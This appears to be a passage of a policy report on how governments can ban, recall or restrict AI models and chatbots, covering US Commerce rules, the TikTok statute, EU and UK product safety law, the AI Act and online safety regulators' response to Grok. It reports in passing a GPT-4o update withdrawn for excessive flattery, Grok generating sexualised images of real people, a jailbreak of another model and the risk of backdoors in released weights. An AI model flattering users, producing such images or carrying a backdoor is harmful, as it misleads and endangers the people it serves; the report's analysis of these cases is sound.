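Commerce imposed the sales ban under its rules on information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. The rules implement a 2019 executive order based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). They designate China, Russia, Iran and several other governments as adversaries, and the technology they cover includes technology integral to artificial intelligence.

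Commerce can prohibit a transaction, or allow it with conditions, only after making two findings. The first is that the technology was designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a company that an adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The second is that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an unacceptable risk to national security.

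| Step | What happens under the rules | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Commerce opens a review itself or after another agency's request | Justice Department request in August 2021 |
| Initial finding | Commerce consults other departments and sends the company its provisional decision | October 2023 |
| Response | The company can dispute the finding or propose safeguards | January 2024 |
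| Final finding | Commerce consults again, decides and publishes the result | Announced on 20 June 2024 |
| Sales ban | The order sets the date | 20 July 2024 |
| Update ban | The order sets the date | 29 September 2024 |

Commerce found that Russia could use its legal power over Kaspersky to obtain customers' data. Kaspersky could also use its antivirus software's deep access to computers to install malicious code, or it could withhold updates that customers needed. The company offered safeguards, but Commerce decided they would not remove the risk. Commerce did not have to prove that Kaspersky had misused the software.

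The order did not recall existing copies or penalise people who kept using them. The 101 days between the announcement and the update ban gave customers time to switch. After that, Kaspersky's programs would gradually become less useful, because antivirus software needs frequent updates to recognise new threats.

The procedure works better against a supplier the government distrusts over the long term than in an emergency. Almost three years passed between the Justice Department's request and the sales ban. A Chinese AI company could replace its best model several times in that period, though an order against the company could also cover the new models.

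### Whether the Commerce rules could stop a Chinese model

By early December 2026 Commerce had apparently not announced a case against DeepSeek or any other Chinese AI developer under these rules. It could still be investigating one, since it does not have to announce a review when it begins.

DeepSeek's app and API would fit the rules well because DeepSeek is a Chinese company under Chinese jurisdiction and its users may type in trade secrets or medical details. Commerce could forbid the company from offering the service to Americans and forbid app stores from distributing it. Unlike the Kaspersky order, such a ban would cut off existing customers at once.

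Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of products. In January 2025 it banned the sale of cars containing certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with model year 2027. A similar rule for AI could cover every Chinese chatbot without Commerce having to investigate each company separately.

In either case, the developer could invoke the IEEPA exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The exemption may fit a chatbot better than Kaspersky's antivirus software, because a chatbot's main product is text.

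### The TikTok statute

Congress avoided that exemption in April 2024 by passing the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which does not depend on IEEPA. The act bars app stores from distributing or updating a covered app, and internet hosting companies from supporting its distribution, unless the foreign owner sells it. Violators face fines of up to $5,000 per user.

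The Supreme Court unanimously rejected TikTok and ByteDance's First Amendment challenge to the act in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech. It found that Congress had targeted foreign control rather than any particular message, so it applied a less demanding test than the one for censorship.

Under that test, the government needed an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and could not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The Court accepted the government's concern that China could collect sensitive data about 170 million American users. It did not rely on the government's other argument, that China could secretly influence what people saw. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and based on TikTok's scale and the amount of data it collected.

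The data argument also applies to chatbots, since people often tell them things they would not post publicly. A ban based on a chatbot's political answers would be harder to defend, because the Court did not decide whether that reason was enough.

The act names ByteDance and covers apps that it operates directly or indirectly. On a literal reading, this includes a ByteDance chatbot such as Doubao, even though Congress was thinking about video. For other companies, the president must find that an app poses a significant national security threat, and the company must meet these conditions:

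- a foreign adversary controls it, which includes having its headquarters in China
- it operates an app or website where people can create accounts to generate, share and view content
- the app or website has more than a million monthly users
- users can produce or distribute content that other users can see, and can view other people's content.

A private chatbot does not clearly meet the last condition, because its answers normally go only to the person who asked. A public gallery of AI images would meet it more easily, and links for sharing conversations might be enough. The definition also applies to the company, so a Chinese firm that runs a large social network might qualify through that network, and this could expose the firm's chatbot to the act.

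The president must notify the public and report to Congress at least 30 days before making the finding. The company then has 270 days to sell the app before the ban begins. The act therefore gives the president no quick way to stop a newly released chatbot.

The president can also choose not to enforce a ban. The TikTok ban took effect on 19 January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a joint venture with American investors took over the US business a year later.

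### Chinese weights on American computers

A ban on DeepSeek's app would not stop an American company from running DeepSeek's weights. Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their cloud platforms within days of its release in January 2025. In February the American search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Users of these versions do not send their questions to DeepSeek, so the argument about data collection that persuaded the Supreme Court to uphold the TikTok law does not apply.

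An order like the Kaspersky order would not work well against these copies. The weights keep working without updates, and a company can retrain them itself. The model may fall behind newer models, but it keeps its existing abilities, including any dangerous ones.

Commerce's rules might allow a stricter order, because they cover the "use" of technology as well as its sale, including technology developed by a Chinese company. Commerce could therefore try to forbid Americans from running DeepSeek's weights at all. An American company could reply that IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and that DeepSeek no longer has an interest in weights it has given away. Even if Commerce won, it could enforce the order more easily against large cloud providers than against someone running the model on a private computer.

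Chinese weights on American servers are still a concern because the developer could have trained in a backdoor, or the model could be good enough at hacking to help criminals. The Commerce rules address backdoors better than hacking ability, because only the backdoor risk depends on who made the model. If a French company published weights that could help someone make a biological weapon, neither the Commerce rules nor the TikTok statute would normally apply, because France is not a foreign adversary. Neither would normally cover an American company's weights either, and section 4713 would only let agencies stop buying from that company.

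## Product safety law and recalls of AI software

Authorities can use product safety law to remove a dangerous product from the market regardless of who made it, whereas the foreign-adversary rules do not cover French or American models. They routinely use it against toys, heaters and cars. Whether they can use it against an AI model depends first on whether the model, or the chatbot built on it, is a "product".

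### Is a chatbot a product?

The broadest definition of a product is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation. It covers "any item" that is intended for consumers or that they are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) say this includes intangible items such as chatbots. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

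The guidelines also say that the regulation does not cover services, which might help a company that runs its model on its own servers. But the regulation does cover things that consumers operate themselves during a service, such as gym machines. By that reasoning, a chatbot app is a product even though its model runs only in a data centre. An API sold only to businesses is harder to fit into the definition of a product.

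Some in the industry opposed treating standalone software as a product while the regulation was being negotiated. *No, standalone software isn't a "product"*, a post on the trade association CCIA's blog, Disruptive Competition Project, complained that the same rules would apply to a piece of code and a pair of socks, and argued that an app was very unlikely to injure anyone or damage property. That argument is weaker for chatbots, because the Commission counts depression, anxiety and poor sleep as safety risks.

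A second EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Market Surveillance Regulation, sets out what national authorities can do about unsafe or non-compliant products. It applies to whatever a list of other EU laws covers and does not itself define "product". The AI Act extends it to AI systems.

British law is narrower. The UK Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* (2025) defines a product as a tangible item, according to Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025). Section 2 lets ministers set requirements for a product's intangible components, including software. They could therefore regulate the model inside a talking toy, but probably not a chatbot that people open in a browser. The Act also does little until ministers write the detailed regulations.

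| Law | What it covers | Software without a device |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | "Any item" that consumers are likely to use | Covered, according to the Commission |
| EU Market Surveillance Regulation | Products under other listed laws | Covered if it is an AI system under the AI Act |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | "Any article, or component part thereof", for consumers | Disputed |
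| UK Product Regulation and Metrology Act | Tangible items, including their software | Probably not covered |

The General Product Safety Regulation also requires a manufacturer to analyse its product's risks before release, write up the results and keep them for ten years in case an authority asks for them. The manufacturer doesn't have to send them to anyone or wait for a reply before releasing the product.

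### An EU case from complaint to recall

Suppose the Dutch authorities receive complaints that a diet chatbot tells users to fast for dangerously long periods. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, they can demand technical documents, sign up under a false identity and reverse-engineer the software. They then assess the risk, which the regulation defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

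If the authorities find that a chatbot could endanger its users' health in foreseeable use, they must tell the company to fix the problem by a deadline. They can ask the company to change the software, issue a warning, withdraw or recall the product, or make it "inoperable". They can also set conditions for further supply, but only if the risk arises in certain circumstances or for certain users, as with a chatbot that is dangerous mainly for people with eating disorders. Unless the case is urgent, the authorities must hear from the company before they decide.

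If the company does nothing, or the risk persists, the authorities must make sure that the product is restricted, banned, withdrawn or recalled. They must also inform the public, the Commission and the other member states, whose authorities will presume that the product breaks the rules unless their own investigation finds otherwise. If the risk is serious, meaning that it needs rapid intervention, they must notify the Commission immediately through the EU's alert system.

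If nothing else will eliminate a serious risk, the authorities can also order a website to remove content that refers to the product, and have access to the site restricted if its operator refuses. Unlike the Commission's power to restrict models, this power could be used against a site that hosts open weights for download, although a court would have to decide whether a file of weights is content "referring to" a product or the product itself.

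### Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act

The AI Act has its own version of this procedure for AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 79, a national authority that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to do so, the authority can impose a provisional ban in its own country.

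| Step | Normal time limit | If the Act prohibits the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most |
| Other states or the Commission object to a national ban | 3 months | 30 days |
| Commission decides a disputed case | 6 months | 60 days |

Both later periods start when the ban is notified. A national ban can therefore take effect within weeks, but a disputed one may take half a year to extend across the EU. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other states must take similar action. If the Commission rejects the ban, the state that imposed it must lift it.

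Article 80 deals with companies that wrongly classify their systems as not high-risk. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, or in products such as medical devices. Article 82 lets the authority order a company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it complies with the Act.

Authorities might be unable to use Article 79 or 82 against a general-purpose chatbot, even one that gives dangerous medical advice. Article 79 allows an order only if the system breaks the Act, and the chatbot might meet every requirement that applies to it, since most of the Act's safety requirements apply to high-risk systems. Article 82 does not require a breach, but it covers only high-risk systems.

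The General Product Safety Regulation could fill this gap, since the Commission's guidelines say it covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products. A company might object that the AI Act already regulates its chatbot and displaces part of the Regulation. No court appears to have ruled on this.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved to the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and against systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure and regulated products such as toys.

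The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, because OpenAI makes both the app and its models. If a Spanish start-up builds a tutoring app on an OpenAI model, the Spanish authorities supervise the app. They also keep their powers over ChatGPT under general product safety law, because the AI Office's exclusive authority covers only the AI Act.

The AI Office can order a withdrawal or recall of the systems it supervises, but it must first notify the national authorities in the markets affected. If a company disobeys, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. If its chatbot earned €1.5 billion a year in the EU, a year of penalties at that rate would take about a third of that revenue, so the company might still gain by stalling. But the Office could add a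 fine of up to 3% of annual turnover.

These powers are firmer than the Commission's power to "request" the withdrawal of a model, and recalling a chatbot may affect the public in much the same way as withdrawing its model. But an order against the ChatGPT app would not by itself stop OpenAI from selling the model to other businesses through its API.

### How many national authorities are ready

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27. The list is a poor measure of how many authorities can run a case, because a country could have an experienced product safety agency but not have sent in its details, or could have named a contact point with no AI specialists.

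No better count seems to exist. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai was still using the March figure in August (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), acknowledges delays in setting up national governance. The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which leaves authorities with fewer grounds for acting. The Act's prohibitions already apply, and since 2 December 2026 they have included offering image generators without reasonable safeguards against non-consensual sexual images of real people.

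### The US commission and the word "article"

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall after a hearing, or ask a federal court for one if the danger is imminent. In practice, companies usually agree to recalls. Section 12 of the U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) lets the Commission sue while other proceedings are pending, and does not require it to compare the costs of an order with its benefits. The Commission can also ask the court to seize the product, though seizure works better for physical goods than for a hosted model.

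The Commission's authority depends on the definition of "consumer product", which the Congressional Research Service report *The Consumer Product Safety Act* describes as broad. A consumer product is an "article" for a consumer's use or enjoyment at home, at school, "in recreation, or otherwise". A chatbot fits this definition well, except for the word "article".

In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court gave "article" its ordinary meaning of a physical thing. It held by two to one that the trade commission's power over imported "articles" did not extend to electronic data, in this case dental models sent to the United States as digital files. The case concerned a different statute, so it does not bind the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), but a chatbot company would cite it. CPSC staff have also been cautious. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer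 Products*, a staff report that the Commission never adopted, treats AI as a feature of other products.

The Commission has clearer legal authority over software when it is part of a device. In 2014 it announced a recall of about 440,000 Nest smoke alarms, which owners could accidentally silence by waving their arms. Nest fixed them with a remote update that disabled the gesture control.

AI toys show how product safety law could affect a frontier model. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG found that Kumma, a talking teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, would discuss sexual topics and tell children where to find matches. The bear was plainly an article, so the Commission could have acted, but it did not need to because the maker suspended sales and OpenAI cut off the maker's access to its models. A recall would have applied only to the toy, leaving the model available to everyone else.

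### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Car safety regulators have much more experience with software recalls. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after cars using it hit stopped emergency vehicles. Autopilot can steer within a lane and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was concerned that Autopilot did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall, and sent the cars a software update over the internet. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering on roads other than motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers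 who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. It immediately opened a second investigation into whether the update had worked. It identified 20 crashes involving updated cars. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The second investigation was apparently still open more than a year later.

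The crashes don't prove that the update failed, because with two million cars on the road, some would have crashed even if it had prevented most misuse. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after it. Tesla made this comparison harder by releasing further updates that seemed to address the same problem but were not part of the recall.

If a repair is inadequate, US law requires the carmaker to replace the car or refund its price. Doing so for two million cars would cost tens of billions of dollars, so the carmaker and the regulator both have strong reasons to agree on a better update instead.

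### When the fix is an update

The Tesla recall might not count as a recall under EU definitions. The two general product safety laws define a recall as a measure to get the product back, and the AI Act adds taking a system out of service or disabling it. An update that leaves a system running does none of these, so it seems closer to a corrective action that makes a recall unnecessary. A reported "recall" of AI software could therefore be a complete shutdown or a change that most users never notice.

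The provider of a hosted model can update it for every user at once, and users cannot refuse the update as they can with downloaded weights. The provider can also restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Anthropic similarly brought Fable 5 back with a new filter.

However, such a fix is hard for a regulator to check. Tests of the Fable 5 filter against the known jailbreak, for example, are weak evidence that it would stop jailbreaks nobody has found yet. The provider may also change the model again soon, so a test result may apply only to a version no longer in use. A regulator would need continuing access to the model, or a rule requiring the provider to report later changes.

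### Liability after the harm

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that defective products cause. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products put on the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

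Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. A company can also be liable for a defect that appears after release if it still controls the product through updates. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. This exemption may protect a university that publishes model weights, but is less likely to protect a company that publishes them to attract customers.

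American courts are also starting to treat chatbots as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for her claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company later agreed to settle.

Liability can influence a release, but the directive gives nobody the power to forbid one. A developer that expects lawsuits may test more carefully, and its insurer may insist on it. The directive also lets courts consider a recall when they decide whether a product was defective, so an order from a safety authority can make later claims easier to win. The threat of damages becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a developer is worth €10 billion, an accident costing €500 billion threatens it no more than one costing €10 billion.

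### Rare disasters and ordinary hazards

The EU's definition of risk does not exclude a small chance of mass harm. Suppose 50,000 homes each have a heater with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone each year. On average, the heaters will kill five people a year. An AI model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 50,000 people would cause an average of 50 deaths a year.

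The heater is still a much easier case. After a year the authority will probably have several deaths to investigate, and it can test the heater in a laboratory. The model will probably have killed nobody, so the authority would have to rely on capability tests and expert forecasts, and the company could produce experts who put the risk a hundred times lower. The General Product Safety Regulation requires authorities to take account of the precautionary principle, which supports acting before the evidence is complete. The US commission would have more trouble persuading a judge that such a danger was "imminent".

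These laws also focus mainly on the people who use a product, and the victims of a cyberattack or pathogen developed with a model's help may never have used the model. However, the Market Surveillance Regulation's definition of a risky product includes dangers to people in general and to public security, and Article 79 of the AI Act is not limited to users.

A developer would probably reply that the criminal is to blame, and that nobody recalls kitchen knives because of stabbings. An authority could argue that weak safeguards against jailbreaks are the same kind of defect as in the Tesla case, where NHTSA pressed for a recall over misuse that the company could foresee and had not done enough to prevent. But the authority could not rely only on a competitor's better safeguards, since under both EU regulations a product is not dangerous just because a safer one exists.

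Apparently, no product safety authority had ordered the withdrawal or recall of a frontier model by early December 2026. To do so over the risk of a pandemic, an authority would need specialists in biology and AI, and agencies that mostly test products such as toys and heaters are unlikely to employ them.

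## Online safety regulators' powers over chatbots and image generators

Online safety laws require internet services to protect users from illegal content, and children from harmful content. Legislators wrote most of these laws with social media, search engines and pornography sites in mind, so the laws cover an AI service only if it works enough like one of these. The main test so far has been Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 three governments blocked it within days of each other, while the UK and the EU opened investigations that were still undecided in December.

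### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly on the site. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. This is a rough estimate, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

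Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Indonesia acted on a Saturday (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*), and Malaysia followed the next day. The Philippines blocked it later that week.

| Authority | Action | Start (2026) | Position in early December 2026 |
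|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Block | 10 January | Lifted on 1 February, after 22 days |
| Malaysia | Block | 11 January | Lifted on 23 January, after 12 days |
| Philippines | Block | Mid-January | Lifted by 25 January |
| Ofcom (UK) | Investigation of X | 12 January | Open, no provisional decision |
| European Commission | Investigation of X | 26 January | Open, no decision |

ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that Indonesia had already restored access to Grok. But the Indonesian ministry announced the restoration only on 1 February, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

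All three governments lifted their blocks in return for promises. Indonesia restored access "conditionally" after X gave a written commitment to improve the service and prevent misuse, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*. Marketing-Interactive reports that the ministry said it would keep checking whether the measures worked and reimpose the ban if it found violations. xAI told the Philippines that it would exclude all pornographic content from the local version of Grok. Malaysia's regulator also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, but did not say what these would involve.

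X began changing the service before any country blocked it. On 9 January it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. A few days later it said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). By then X faced the blocks, the British investigation and public anger, so it is hard to say which had the most effect.

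The changes were also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). A government that restores access based on a company's promise needs a way to check whether the company has kept it.

### Which chatbots the UK Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, explained in February 2026 that the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography (Ofcom, 2026).

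Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces:

| What the chatbot does | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Answers privately without searching the internet | Nothing, unless the answer is pornographic |
| Generates pornography privately | Age checks to keep children out |
| Searches several websites for an answer | Duties on illegal content and child safety |
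| Makes an image that users share on the same service | Duties on illegal content and child safety |

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom could investigate X, where users saw each other's Grok images, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. It could investigate only whether xAI used proper age checks on that app. The Act would also not cover a private conversation in which a chatbot gave a user instructions for making a nerve agent without searching the web.

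Parliament and the government changed the law in 2026, partly in response to Grok. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The offence applies to the person who makes the request, and the chatbot provider's liability is a separate question. The government then promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers do this by amending the Online Safety Act through regulations. Until they make those regulations, private chatbots remain outside the duties. The power covers only illegal content, so ministers cannot use it to regulate a model's hacking ability.

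The government separately planned to ban "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Burton notes in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* that this raised the question of whether a ban would cover a multi-purpose system like Grok.

### From an Ofcom investigation to a court order

Ofcom begins by gathering evidence, and can fine a company that does not answer its questions fully and on time. If it has reasonable grounds to think a company broke the law, it issues a provisional decision. The company can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

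According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the X case was still at the evidence stage on 14 October, nine months after it began. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March with their own accounts and devices. They found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom then dropped the child safety part of the case, without making a finding, to speed up the part on illegal content.

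Companies can also slow an investigation by disputing requests for information. In autumn 2026 Meta, X and TikTok lost a court challenge to Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it in the UK. Ofcom cannot impose these "business disruption measures" itself. Before making an order, the court must find it proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm. Ofcom said in February that it was unlikely to seek blocks routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression.

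In October Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained to a House of Lords committee why these orders are slow. In a letter, Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, describes several obstacles:

- Ofcom can apply only while the service is still breaking the rules, so a site that blocks British users during the case can return later.
- An interim order takes nearly as much evidence as a full one.
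- Ofcom cannot get an order just because a company has not paid its fine.

Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order urgent interim action. Fines alone had achieved little by then. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, but only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000. Most of the 11 were small foreign services. Griffiths expected larger companies to pay more readily, and they are more likely to have British assets that bailiffs can seize.

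### Australia's removal notices and companion codes

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of an intimate image posted without consent, normally within 24 hours. The power covers altered and AI-generated images, and the Commissioner can send the order to the platform, the company that hosts the image or the person who posted it. This can help a victim much sooner than an investigation would. But each order applies to particular material, and an image generator can produce a replacement in seconds.

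Industry codes regulate the service itself. Industry bodies write them, and the Commissioner registers and enforces them. Since 9 March 2026 they have covered AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Companies must keep children away from companions that can produce sexually explicit material or content encouraging self-harm, which in practice means checking users' ages. The penalty for a breach is up to A$49.5 million. Adults can still use the same companions, because the codes restrict children's access without forbidding the model's behaviour.

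An Australian industry standard in force since December 2024 applies more directly to models. It covers generative AI services with a high risk of producing material such as child sexual abuse images. It also covers websites that distribute models for download, which few online safety rules address. However, the standard concerns the same kinds of illegal material as the rest of the regime, so it would not require a site to remove a model for being good at hacking.

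To shut down a whole service, the Commissioner must apply to the Federal Court. The provider must have broken the law at least twice in the previous 12 months, and the service's continued operation must pose a significant risk to community safety. A newly released chatbot would be very unlikely to meet the first condition.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. X has been designated, so it must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover if it fails to do so.

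Vergnolle finds that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, a large platform that adds a chatbot will have to include it in its risk assessment.

The argument does not apply to standalone chatbots, for which the most plausible route is designation as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT, and it has apparently not designated any chatbot since.

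The Commission can order urgent interim measures against a designated service if users risk serious damage and it has provisionally found that the company broke the Act. The threat of such an order may be enough to make a company act. In April 2024 the Commission announced plans to suspend a TikTok feature that paid users to watch videos, and TikTok suspended the feature itself two days later. In the Grok case, the Commission could in principle have ordered X to switch off image editing while leaving the rest of X running, but it apparently never did.

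The Commission can seek to suspend a whole service only after exhausting its other powers, and only if the infringement is still causing serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. It then asks the regulator in the company's home country, which for X is Ireland, to go to a national court, which can restrict access for four weeks and extend the restriction. Child sexual abuse images would probably count as a crime threatening people's safety, but sexualised images of adults might not.

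### A block in a day, an investigation in a year

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok without first going to court. Malaysia's regulator had sent notices to X and xAI earlier in the same month and considered their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report images. Ofcom's investigation had been running for three weeks when Indonesia lifted its block, and for almost 11 months by early December.

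EU cases can take even longer. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached provisional findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still respond before any final decision.

A fast block cuts off people who use the chatbot for homework or translation along with those who abuse it, and determined users can often get around it with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. The power is also easy to misuse. In July 2025 a Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's answers after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. The slower procedure lets a company contest the evidence and lets outsiders check the reasons for a decision.

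But a regulator can change a company's behaviour before finishing an investigation. X announced its limits on undressing people in images within days of Ofcom opening its investigation. If a company makes a partial fix and then waits, however, the regulator may need many more months to force it to do the rest. An interim power like the one Griffiths proposes would help most at that stage.

### The EU ban on nudification

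Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person. Unlike the duties in the Digital Services Act, it applies to apps of any size and before anyone shares the material.

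The ban covers only some of the systems that can produce such images. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider breaks it if the system is intended to make them, as with an app advertised for undressing people in photographs. A provider also breaks it if the system's design makes such results "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider has not taken reasonable technical measures to prevent them. A business that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such images.

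Grok as it worked on X in early January would probably have met the second test, because thousands of users were getting the images with simple requests. A general image generator that normally refuses such requests probably would not meet it just because an expert once tricked it into producing a nude picture.

According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, and national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers. The Commission's AI Office would be responsible for Grok, however, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot.

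The rule's wording gives the authorities considerable discretion. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new ban. Draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the final version appears, providers must judge for themselves which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". The Commission is also asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

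Digital rights groups were divided about the ban. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), an April paper for the research group AlgorithmWatch, welcomes the plan but wants it designed carefully to spare legitimate uses. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the European digital rights network EDRi, complains that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong process. It adds that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones against X. That is a fair criticism about X, but the Digital Services Act's risk duties do not apply to a nudification app with 50,000 users.

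The ban is formally a condition on release, and legislators could write the same kind of rule for help with biological weapons. That rule would be much harder to enforce, because an official can recognise a prohibited image at a glance, but only an expert can judge whether a chatbot's laboratory advice would help someone make a weapon. A dangerous answer might also be only one of hundreds of steps towards a weapon, so it may not prove a breach by itself as a prohibited image does.

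### The model behind the service

Regulators reacted quickly to Grok because anyone with an X account could find the harmful images, so no government had to test the model or predict what it might do. A chatbot that helped someone break into a hospital's network would do so in a private conversation, and the regulator might learn of it only after the attack. Outside China, where officials test a chatbot's answers before launch, online safety regulators mostly depend on users' complaints and published reports to find problems.

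The orders also apply to services rather than to the models behind them. Indonesia blocked access to Grok within the country, but xAI kept running the model for users elsewhere. An order about image editing on X would leave the model available through xAI's API, so a business could build a new app on it under another name. Griffiths wants courts to be able to extend an order to copies of a blocked website, but two apps built on the same model may share nothing else that a court could recognise.

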